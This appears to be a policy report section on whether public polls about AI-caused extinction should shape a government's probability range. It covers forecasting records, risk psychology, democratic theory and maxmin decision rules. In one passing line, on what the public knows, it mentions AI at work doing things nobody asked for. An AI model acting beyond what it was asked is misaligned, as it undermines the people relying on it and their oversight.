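One of LEAP's questions was about the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR measures a task by the time a human expert needs for it, and a model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP's respondents forecast the longest such horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, when the record stood at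 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The public's median was therefore too low before the survey had even closed. The experts' and superforecasters' medians could still prove right, but only if the record rose by less than half an hour in almost eight months. If it doubled once more, to 6.2 hours, the public's median would be 3.2 hours too low and the superforecasters' 2.7, and every group would have missed by far more than the half hour separating their medians. The final figure may remain uncertain, since METR has warned that its current tasks don't measure the longest horizons reliably.

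The same survey asked when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, so the actual date should show much more clearly which group was most accurate.

Forecasts about mathematics show a similar pattern. In LEAP's first wave, the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. QbitAI, a technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of the benchmark's hardest tier. LEAP's question excluded that tier, but a model that can solve so many of the hardest problems has presumably exceeded both forecasts on the easier ones.

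LEAP also asked when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting ability. Superforecasters answered 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a July 2026 analysis that suggested AI had already matched superforecasters but not yet outperformed them. Good Judgment, which recruits superforecasters and so has a stake in the answer, disputes the result in *Not So Fast* because the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. If the July result holds up, the public's estimate will probably have been the furthest off again.

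Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. This is one writer's scoring, and superforecasters rank lower in it than on LEAP's time-horizon question, but the public does badly on both.

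The public also seems slower to revise its views. LEAP asked twice, about nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 means the technology of a decade and 8 means the technology of a century. Superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points, experts' by 0.20, and the public's by 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25.

To test whether careless respondents make the public's forecasts worse, Murphy and colleagues compared people's LEAP forecasts with their accuracy in earlier studies. The correlations ranged from −0.2 to 0.27, and even the strongest would explain only about 7% of the variation in how people ranked. Less accurate people tended to predict faster progress on drug discovery, self-driving cars, electricity use and the hardest open mathematics problems, while more accurate people tended to predict faster progress on AI investment and the use of AI for companionship.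 Keeping only the public's best forecasters would therefore not have brought its answers systematically closer to the experts'.

### How people judge small probabilities and rates

Extinction estimates pose an extra difficulty because most are small. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. People overestimated rare causes such as botulism and tornadoes and underestimated common ones such as stroke and diabetes. They still ranked the causes in roughly the right order, which fits the finding that rankings of extinction risks are more stable than the numerical estimates. The estimates also depended on the example people were given. Those first told the number of deaths from electrocution gave lower estimates than those told the much larger number from car accidents.

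People make the same mistake about shares of the population. In a 2022 YouGov survey, Americans estimated on average that 27% of American adults were Muslim and 21% were transgender, but the true share of each is about 1%. Their average estimate for car ownership was 66%, but the true share was 88%. *Bias and Ignorance in Demographic Perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2018) argues that when people are unsure, they move their answer from what they know towards a middling starting guess, so they overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones. On this account, someone can overestimate a minority's size without holding any particular false belief about that minority.

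If extinction estimates work the same way, the effect is large. Suppose people start from even odds and move only halfway, on a log-odds scale, toward the probability their knowledge supports. Someone whose knowledge supports 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, then gives odds of about 1 to 10, which is 9%. Under this assumption, an answer of 15% (Rethink Priorities' median) would correspond to knowledge that supports about 3%, and an answer of 2% (the tournament's public survey) to about 0.04%. The first corrected figure is above the example policy's 1% threshold, and the second is far below it. The halfway assumption is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how far people's extinction estimates shift toward even odds. Correcting the "1 in X" answers by the same rule would make them even smaller.

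In their research on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people choosing between gambles often act as though a 1% chance were several times larger. This finding concerns how people use a probability they already know. Someone who correctly estimates that a fire is unlikely may still buy insurance against it, so these experiments don't show that people overestimate the chance of extinction.

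People also find it hard to see how a small risk builds up over time. In 1978, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein noted that the chance of dying on one car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, but that over a driving lifetime of about 40,000 trips it came to about 1 in 100. People who saw the lifetime figure were more favourable towards seat belts. Similarly, a 0.1% chance of extinction each year amounts to about 7% by 2100, and someone could dismiss the first figure and be alarmed by the second without noticing that they describe the same risk. Overlooking this build-up makes people underestimate long-run danger, while the pull towards the middle makes them overestimate it, and nobody knows which effect is stronger in the polls.

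### Experts and superforecasters have misjudged AI too

The specialists' own forecasting record on AI is poor. The table gives the average probability that tournament participants assigned in 2022 to each of four AI results that occurred by July 2025.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
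| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all the resolved questions, individual participants were also no more accurate than two simple rules, which assumed either that nothing would change or that existing trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. They are useless for judging the risk of extinction, which would end the trends they assume will continue.

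*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports the same mistake in biology. Experts and superforecasters expected certain dangerous capabilities of language models to appear in 2030 at the earliest, but some of them probably already existed when they made their forecasts.

Forecasters sometimes err in the other direction. In the tournament, they overestimated progress in green technology. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true amount was 0.01 million. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey were close to the outcome on most AI benchmarks, though the participants were unusually interested in AI and expected fast progress. Benchmarks don't settle how capable AI is, however. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that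 AI's 80% time horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. On that evidence, forecasts of slower progress look more accurate than they do on benchmarks.

People who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate extinction risk, because whether powerful AI would kill everyone is a separate question from when it will arrive. Experts do consider a catastrophe more likely if AI advances rapidly, so faster progress is a reason for them to raise their estimates. But it does not support the public's estimates. The public expected slower progress than experts did, so it can't have arrived at a higher median extinction risk than the superforecasters by foreseeing rapid advances.

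Skill at short-run forecasting may not carry over to questions about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on short-run questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only 38 questions and nearly all the participants were skilled, so a correlation would be hard to detect.

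A more basic problem is how far ahead the estimates look. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The year 2100 is about 90 times as far away as 300 days.

### Whether unproven skill justifies equal weight

Nobody has shown skill at forecasting extinction, but that is not a reason to give the public's estimate as much weight as anyone else's. A lack of evidence that experts can forecast extinction is not evidence that the public can. For example, a random number generator also has no track record on extinction, and nobody would give its output equal weight.

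There are several ways to weight sources equally, and a lack of evidence gives no reason to prefer one of them, so equal weighting is not a neutral default. One government might give experts, superforecasters and the public a third each. Another might count every person equally, which would leave the specialists with almost no influence. Yet another might count each survey equally, which would make the result depend on how many polls newspapers had paid for.

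Members of the public were much less accurate on the resolved tournament questions. Those questions are very different from extinction, but the results are still some evidence, and it would be odd if knowing more about AI and handling probabilities better made no difference. Someone who thinks these skills become useless over 75 years has a reason to trust experts less. That would justify widening the plausible range around the experts' figures in both directions, but not choosing the public's median as its limit.

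Other arguments for including the public do not depend on accuracy. People may have a claim to be heard on a risk they would bear, even if they estimate it poorly.

### Whether lay answers repeat what experts have said

Even an accurate lay estimate would be of little use if respondents had taken it from experts the decision-maker has already consulted, because using both would count the same source twice.

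Suppose a government puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. A group of experts then issues a warning, which the government judges to be five times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The odds rise to 5 to 99, or about 5%. Newspapers report the warning, and a poll then finds that the public is alarmed. If the government treats the poll as separate evidence of the same strength, it multiplies the odds by five again and reaches 25 to 99, or about 20%, even though nobody has learned anything more about AI since the warning.

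Double counting does harm when a government averages its sources, or treats the public's agreement as confirmation that the experts are right. If the public repeats a figure that is already inside the plausible range, adding that figure does not change the range.

Much of what the polls have measured seems to be people repeating what they have heard. The share of Americans who name AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction rose steeply while well-known researchers and executives repeatedly warned of the danger. The Harvard attendees who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates most after listening to Nate Soares, so their new answers partly reflected his views. The public also hears a skewed sample of expert opinion, since a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance within a decade is more newsworthy than one who gives it 0.1%. Poll answers may therefore reflect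 the views of the most alarming experts rather than those of the typical expert.

Experts also copy one another. They read the same papers and often know one another's estimates, so a survey of 2,778 researchers contains far fewer than 2,778 independent judgements. This is a reason to be cautious about expert surveys too, but it doesn't make the public's answers more independent of the experts.

A pollster could measure how much respondents are repeating what they have heard by asking what they had heard about AI risk, and from whom, before asking for a probability. If the estimates rose and fell with the warnings people remembered, the poll would mostly reflect news coverage. Respondents who had heard nothing would be independent of the experts, but they would also have the least information, and many of their answers would be non-attitudes, meaning answers given without a real opinion behind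 them.

The public has some knowledge that experts lack. Millions of people use AI at work, where they see how often it does something nobody asked for and whether anyone checks its output. A question about the probability of extinction captures little of this, because few respondents know how to turn what they have seen into a probability. Asking about the experiences themselves would be more informative, and researchers could use the answers to judge how quickly people would notice a system going wrong.

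## The democratic case for counting the public's views

If a company plans to store explosives beside a village, the villagers can demand a say because they live there, even if they know too little about explosives to estimate the chance of an explosion. The public may have a similar claim to be heard about AI-caused extinction, even though they have forecast AI progress less accurately than experts.

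The democratic case could support giving the public a say in whether AI companies may take the risk, how cautious a government should be, or what the probability is. Only a say in the probability would allow poll results to directly change either end of the plausible range.

### The people who bear the risk

The simplest democratic argument starts from exposure:

1. AI-caused extinction would kill people who never agreed to the development of AI.
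2. Anyone who faces a serious risk without having chosen it has a right to a say in how society judges that risk.
3. Judging a risk includes deciding which probabilities to take seriously.
4. Therefore, the public has a right to a say in which probabilities a government takes seriously.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Using a chatbot hardly amounts to accepting a risk of extinction, and people who never use one face the same risk.

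The second premise is less clear, because "judging" a risk can mean deciding whether to accept it or estimating how large it is. The villagers plausibly have a right to help decide whether the explosives may be there. But a vote that the explosives could not go off would not make them safer, because a probability is a claim about the world that no vote can settle. Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, made a similar point about Politico's September 2026 poll, warning readers not to assume that majority opinion is a good guide to reality on this subject.

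Opinions about probability should depend on evidence, even if nothing in the world fixes the probability of an event that can happen only once and an expert's figure is therefore just another opinion. Being exposed to a danger isn't evidence of how likely it is. If the company moved the explosives to an identical building in another village, different people would have a right to a say, but the chance of an explosion would be the same.

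Exposure to a risk justifies some say in the estimate, but not a vote on the number. The villagers can demand to see the company's safety study, hire their own engineer and insist that the company answer the engineer's objections. Likewise, citizens can demand that a government explain why its range for AI stops at 0.8% rather than 5%. They would then influence the range through their reasons, and the government could reject a bad reason however many people shared it.

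### Who defines what is plausible

Another argument concerns the people who produce the estimates. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021), who both worked at research centres devoted to existential risk, argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach combines the hope that technology will turn humans into something better, the view that the best future contains the most total well-being, and the view that effects on the distant future matter most. Few people hold all three. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted even consequentialism, the broader family of theories that judge actions by their outcomes.

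Cremer and Kemp also call the field elitist, because a random draw from the population would be very unlikely to produce it and it has growing influence over policy. Most of its researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few technology billionaires provide much of the money. Applied to the plausible range, the argument is:

1. A small and unrepresentative group produces the estimates of extinction risk that governments hear.
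2. The group's values affect those estimates.
3. No such group should alone define what is plausible for everyone else.
4. Therefore, people outside the group, including the general public, should help to define it.

The second premise has good support. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6. Journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, but it also covers futures in which people survive and humanity permanently loses its potential. Whether a future without industry would count as such a loss depends on what a person values.

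The first premise is weaker for AI now than it was in 2021. Grace and colleagues selected researchers for publishing on AI rather than for studying existential risk, and superforecasters are selected for their forecasting record. Neither group represents the public, but governments no longer have to rely on one small community for estimates.

The premises also don't imply that a poll is the remedy. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct. Seismologists are unrepresentative too, but nobody would correct an earthquake forecast by polling the public. If a group of experts is too narrow, a government can add disaster researchers, historians and engineers, or experts from other countries.

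Cremer and Kemp believe wider participation would also make judgements more accurate. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group whose members are individually better. In Hong and Page's model, however, everyone can recognise a better solution once somebody finds it. Nobody can recognise the correct probability of extinction like this, so the model gives little support to averaging poll answers.

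Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers study the likelihood of extinction separately from its ethics, and that assemblies of ordinary citizens deliberate on policies before governments adopt them. These reforms don't require the public to estimate probabilities.

An earlier dispute in physics shows why this separation is useful. Around 2000, two groups of physicists examined whether experiments at new particle colliders could create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. One group calculated that the chance was below 1 in 50 million. With six billion people alive, that limit still allowed up to 120 expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die). *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) objects that scientists chosen by those in charge of the experiments were using their personal standards to decide how much risk was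 acceptable. Physicists are the right people to calculate the limit, but their expertise can't establish whether an experiment is worth that risk.

### Dread, control and consent

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rate the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a group of risk experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the League members and students estimated that nuclear power killed the fewest people in a normal year of anything on the list, so their ratings must have reflected something besides annual deaths. Slovic's research suggests that people consider a risk greater when they dread it, cannot control it, did not consent to it, or think it could kill many people at once.

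When most people judge a risk, they consider how much they dread the harm, whether they can control it and whether they consented to it, while experts usually estimate only its probability and size. A government that relies on experts alone therefore ignores part of what its citizens mean by risk.

Dread and lack of consent may make an outcome worse, but they don't make it more likely. Slovic's respondents distinguished how bad an outcome was from how likely it was when the question allowed it, since they rated nuclear power's risk as high but gave a low estimate of deaths. When a pollster asks people to rate "the risk" of extinction, as Politico's did, their answers probably mix the two. It would be a mistake to treat those answers as probabilities or to ignore them.

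In the report's example policy, these concerns belong in the loss from extinction. If that loss is L units, continuing AI development is worth −Lp and restricting it is worth −Lp/2 − 5, so restriction is better when

p > 10 / L

With a loss of 1,000 units, the threshold is 1%. If citizens consider extinction twice as bad when a few companies impose it on everyone as when nobody causes it, the loss is 2,000 units and the threshold falls to 0.5%. A maxmin government whose probability range runs from 0.1% to 0.8% would then restrict AI, even though its range has not changed.

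### Sunstein and Kahan on public fear

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks governments should be wary of public fear. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that vivid events and other people's alarm lead the public to misjudge dangers. One mistake he describes is probability neglect, in which people with strong feelings about an outcome give little weight to how likely it is. In a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the possible harm was losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18, so the probability made far more difference.

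Sunstein concludes that "democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to their blunders". He would leave much of risk regulation to expert agencies that compare costs and benefits. But his argument doesn't imply that the public overestimates the danger from AI. In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) says that people sometimes fear things that pose no significant danger and sometimes neglect serious ones.

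In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argue that people judge a danger partly by what it implies about how society should work, a process they call cultural cognition, and do not simply calculate badly. Someone who values free markets and established authority tends to doubt that industry is dangerous, because the danger would be a reason for regulation, while someone who distrusts commerce for creating inequality tends to believe in the danger for the same reason. On this account, experts who dismiss public fears may be overriding citizens' values as well as correcting their mistakes.

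The debate led Dan Kahan and his colleagues to test whether better reasoning brings people closer to the facts, as the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) recounts. They showed people a table of results from a made-up study. When the study concerned a skin cream, people who were good with numbers were more likely to read the table correctly, whatever their politics. When it concerned gun control, skill with numbers helped a lot if the correct answer suited a person's politics but very little if it didn't, so the most numerate people were the most divided.

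Sunstein replied that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality, the limits on people's time and mental capacity that lead them into error. For example, people rely on the views of those around them because they can't check everything themselves. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that simply dismissing public perceptions as such errors is incompatible with democracy, and that worldviews shape experts' assessments too. But they conceded that they had overstated their case if it led readers to think a democracy must respect every culturally grounded belief, however mistaken.

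They have a point about experts. Slovic and others found that toxicologists working in industry considered chemicals less dangerous than those in universities did. The space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, is another example. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were much closer.

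Engineers at the company that supplied the shuttle's seals warned against launching *Challenger* in the cold, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The managers should have listened to the engineers, who knew about the seals and had less interest in a launch. Polling the public would not have helped. For AI, this suggests that a government should consult experts whose income doesn't depend on AI companies, and widen its probability range if it can't tell which way its experts are biased. It doesn't support using the public's figure to correct the experts', because the public knows less and has biases of its own.

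The exchange leaves open how to find out what people would want if they had the facts. Suppose a citizen wants to restrict AI and thinks the chance of extinction is 15%. An ordinary poll can't show whether she would still want this if she thought the chance was 0.1%. A pollster could find out by telling respondents to assume a certain probability and then asking which policy they prefer. If different respondents were given different probabilities, their answers would show how much risk the public is willing to accept, whatever people believed about AI beforehand.

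Kahan defends Sunstein on different grounds in *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (Balkinization, 2005). He suggests that talk of costs and benefits may allow a government to regulate without declaring whose vision of society is right. That advantage has some value for AI regulation, now that American opinion on AI's dangers has started to divide along party lines.

### Citizens choose the aims and experts supply the facts

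In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of society, while experts and officials work out how to achieve them. For AI, citizens would decide how much progress to give up for more safety, and experts would estimate the probability of extinction with and without restrictions. Polls would therefore matter only when they are about aims, not probabilities.

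In practice, the public's job of choosing goals overlaps with the experts' job of estimating risks. Citizens can't sensibly say how much progress to give up without some idea of the danger, and experts make choices that evidence alone can't settle. For instance, the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament had to decide how few survivors would count as extinction.

A more serious problem arises when the experts disagree. In that tournament, the median estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The example policy's 1% threshold lies between them, so a government that has to choose one group's figure is in effect choosing the policy. Evidence about each group's accuracy should guide the choice but doesn't settle it, and the experts can't settle it by their own authority because the dispute is partly about who the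 relevant experts are.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. A doctor may know best which operation a patient needs, but must still get the patient's consent. Estlund argues that political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people disagree about who is wise enough to rule. He also worries that the best-educated citizens might share biases that nobody has yet identified.

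Estlund's argument is good grounds for denying a group of AI experts the power to impose a policy, but it doesn't support the public's estimate of the risk. A patient who refuses an operation hasn't shown that the doctor was wrong about the chance of success. Estlund also thinks that democratic procedures must do better than chance at reaching good decisions, which gives a democracy a reason to use expert knowledge. An elected government could appoint a panel to estimate the risk and act on its figures, much as governments already rely on drug regulators. The panel would get its authority from the government, which voters could remove.

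### How much evidence is needed to rule a probability out

A better argument for a public role in building the range comes from the philosophy of science. In 1953 Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis with certainty, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough. He thought this should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We need much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

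Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices scientists make earlier in their research. Pathologists who looked at the same rat liver slides from a study of the toxic chemical dioxin disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the unclear cases as tumours raises the chance that regulators will restrict a harmless dose, and leaving them out raises the chance that they will permit a harmful one. Price quotes Douglas on how institutions treat such errors. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

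The same reasoning applies to a plausible range. Suppose a government is considering whether to drop the figure of 5% from its range. Let q be the chance that dropping it would be a mistake, M the loss if it is a mistake, and K the loss from keeping the figure when the government should have dropped it. Dropping the figure makes sense only if qM is less than (1 − q)K, which means

q < K / (K + M)

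If missing a real danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the government should drop the figure only if the chance of a mistake is below 1%. If it is 999 times as bad, the chance must be below 0.1%, even though the evidence is the same. A government that needs a range may also be unable to give an exact value for q, but the standard still gets stricter as the stakes rise.

K and M depend on values, so the public has a claim to influence them. This gives citizens a say in how cautious the government should be when it rules figures out, but not in how well the evidence supports a figure. If they demand more caution, a figure that some evidence supports may stay in the range, but their demand adds no support to a figure based only on a poll.

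In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. This works if they can give a single probability, but giving a plausible range means rejecting the probabilities outside it. A range that excluded nothing would run from 0 to 1, and a maxmin government would then prepare for certain extinction. Jeffrey's idea still suggests a fair arrangement, in which experts report how strongly the evidence supports each probability and elected politicians decide how much support a probability needs to stay in the range.

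A government risks counting caution several times. The 1,000 units in the example policy already reflect how bad extinction would be. If the government also keeps weakly supported figures because extinction would be so bad, and then applies maxmin, it has added caution at three points. Each step may be reasonable, but together they could produce a policy more cautious than anyone wanted, so the public would need to judge the resulting policy as well as the separate steps.

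Price applies the argument to AI. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might destroy the species. In the tournament's follow-up survey, the public's median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 1 in 30 million, which would be acceptable by that standard. The comparison is loose because it sets a risk per flight against a risk over a whole century. But it shows that policy still depends on the probability of extinction, even if the public demands extreme caution.

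Price also considers a well-known objection to such reasoning, Pascal's mugging. In one version, a stranger who claims to be a wizard promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for a wallet. If tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes always count, the victim should hand it over. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of many expert estimates, but the answer relies on the figures in dispute. Cremer and Kemp suggest that a danger should meet a minimum standard of plausibility before it receives attention. Anyone who wants public caution to widen the range needs a limit like this, because without one any figure could be included, however poorly supported.

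Caution about AI also has downsides. If restrictions delayed a cure for cancer, people who could have lived would die, and K would be larger. Price is right that missing a danger to everyone is the worse mistake, but citizens should judge how much worse it is.

### What people value about avoiding extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first surveyed 183 Americans, and 78% of them said human extinction would be bad. Asked how strongly they felt that humanity needed to prevent it, respondents gave an average answer of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also considered funding for preventing extinction somewhat more important than funding for other areas of government, such as education and health care.

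The next experiments tested what people find bad about extinction. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who think mainly about the victims should choose the first difference, because it involves four times as many deaths. People who think mainly about humanity's future should choose the second, because humanity can recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing all of them.

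Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British and 855 American participants to one of five versions. The table shows the share who chose the second difference and so considered extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
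| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

When given no further information, most people seem to care mainly about those who would die. Of 28 people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause, 24 considered extinction uniquely bad when asked the same version of the question. This supports Cremer and Kemp's claim that the field's values differ from the public's, although the sample was small.

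The difference could greatly affect policy. Someone who considers the first difference greater must think that extinction is less than twice as bad as the death of 80% of humanity. Some philosophers instead count the people who could live in the future. Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate is at least 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million times the present population. If the 1,000 units in the example policy represent only the people alive today, multiplying them by a million to include future people lowers the threshold from 1% to 1 in 100 million, with the cost of restriction unchanged. Even the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million would then justify restricting AI.

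Letting the public decide how cautious to be could therefore make a government less cautious than many specialists would like. The public's values are also hard to measure. In a study by Schubert and colleagues, a short reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share of participants who considered extinction uniquely bad. The researchers think many people had failed to consider the long-term consequences, and they found that more reflective participants were more likely to call extinction uniquely bad. But participants may instead have taken the reminder as a sign of what the researchers considered important. Either way, a single poll question can't establish how much caution the public wants, even if it is about values rather than probabilities.

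### Polls, parliaments and citizens' assemblies

Polls have several weaknesses as a way of giving the public a democratic say on AI extinction risk. Everyone on Earth would bear the risk, but most of the polls have asked only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. The six countries in Politico's survey together make up about 8%. The US government can legitimately use an American poll to learn what its own citizens want, but the poll doesn't represent people in India or Nigeria, whom American policy would also affect.

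Pollsters also interview only adults, although children have more years of life to lose. People who haven't been born can't answer. Philosophers disagree about whether extinction would wrong people who would then never exist, but today's children clearly have a stake. The results in the table above suggest that adults won't reliably consider later generations unless someone reminds them.

Most poll respondents answer within seconds and without discussion, and their views can shift when they learn more. Sponsors also choose the questions and the options. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, far more voters supported a ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation than when it was safety standards, so a sponsor who offered only a choice between a ban and no regulation could present the ban as what the public wants.

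Elected legislatures have legal authority, can question experts, and can amend a policy when the evidence changes. Voters can remove legislators who perform badly. But elections reveal little about what voters want on AI, since few voters treat it as a top issue. Legislators also think about the next election and hear more from companies that can afford lobbyists.

In a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group hears evidence from experts, deliberates over several weekends and then makes recommendations. France's 150-member climate assembly of 2019 and 2020 proposed, among other measures, making severe environmental damage a crime called ecocide, and parliament later passed a much weaker version. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended easier access to abortion in 2017, and 66% of voters approved a constitutional change in a referendum the following year.

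| | Opinion poll | Legislature | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | A thousand or more people, usually from one country | Elected politicians | About 100 to 150 people drawn by lot |
| Do they hear evidence first? | Rarely | Yes, but often from lobbyists too | Yes |
| Who chooses the questions? | The sponsor | Legislators and the government | Usually the government |
| Can it make law? | No | Yes | No |

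Citizens' assemblies share some of the weaknesses of polls. Most people who are invited decline, and the organisers choose the experts and the briefing material, so a biased organiser has even more opportunities to influence the result than a biased pollster. With 150 members, the margin of sampling error is about 8 percentage points when opinion is split nearly evenly. Most assemblies also draw their members from a single country. But members can ask experts how they arrived at a figure and explain why they want more or less caution, which poll respondents can't do.

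Assemblies and legislatures can also attach conditions to what they accept. Cremer and Kemp warn that governments have often used fear of a catastrophe to justify emergency powers, and that fear of extinction could justify extreme ones. A citizen may take the danger seriously and still oppose mass surveillance to prevent it. If a government uses her poll answer to raise its upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, her answer helps justify every restriction based on that bound, including those she opposes.

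Ireland's experience suggests a way to combine citizens' assemblies, parliamentary votes and polls. A parliament could ask an assembly how much economic growth or medical progress it would give up to reduce a stated risk of extinction, and then vote on the assembly's recommendation. Pollsters could put the same trade-off, in several wordings, to a much larger sample to find out whether people outside the assembly agreed.

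## Ways of putting poll results into the range

A government could add poll figures to its plausible range in several ways, or leave them out and let the public influence the decision in another way. The five rules below go from admitting every poll answer to admitting none. Each is applied to the same estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median is 0.38% and the AI experts' is 3%. The public's is 15%, 2% or 1 in 30 million, depending on the survey and the response format. In the example policy, restricting AI is better than continuing if the probability is above 1%.

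### Admitting every respondent's number

If n people answer a poll with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the most inclusive rule is

range = [lowest pᵢ, highest pᵢ]

*Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), an economics paper about societies that use maxmin, considers the case in which society doesn't rule out any individual's belief. If we treat a large poll this way, the range will cover almost every possible probability, because some people will answer zero and others close to 100%.

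A maxmin government then compares −1,000 for continuing with −505 for restricting, and restricts. It would still restrict if doing so caused a loss of 499 units, nearly half the loss from extinction. A conservative government that acts only when every probability in its set favours the change would never restrict, however small the loss from restriction, because restriction has no benefit at a probability of zero. The range no longer contains any information about AI, so the policy depends entirely on the decision rule.

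If the range must include every answer, polling more people makes it more likely that a joke answer sets the upper end. Suppose one person in a thousand answers 100% as a joke. A poll of 1,000 people has a 63% chance of including at least one such answer, and a poll of 5,000 has a 99% chance.

Discarding the lowest and highest 5% of answers would help only a little. About 13% of adults would answer zero to Rethink Priorities' question, so the lower bound would stay at zero. Given that survey's median of 15% and mean of 26%, the upper bound would still be at least 30%.

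Including every opinion in the range makes sense for a small panel whose members each have evidence that the others can't dismiss. Even then, Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2004) argue that applying maxmin to the whole initial set amounts to assuming extreme pessimism.

### Adding the public's median as one more source

A government could instead treat the public as a single source. If S is the set of figures it already uses and m is the public's median, then

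range = [lowest figure in S and m, highest figure in S and m]

The table shows the worst-case value of each option.

| Figures in the range | Upper bound | Continuing | Restricting | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | −3.8 | −6.9 | Continue |
| Superforecasters, public (2%) | 2% | −20 | −15 | Restrict |
| Superforecasters, public (1 in 30 million) | 0.38% | −3.8 | −6.9 | Continue |
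| Superforecasters, experts | 3% | −30 | −20 | Restrict |
| Superforecasters, experts, public (2% or 1 in 30 million) | 3% | −30 | −20 | Restrict |
| Superforecasters, experts, public (15%) | 15% | −150 | −80 | Restrict |

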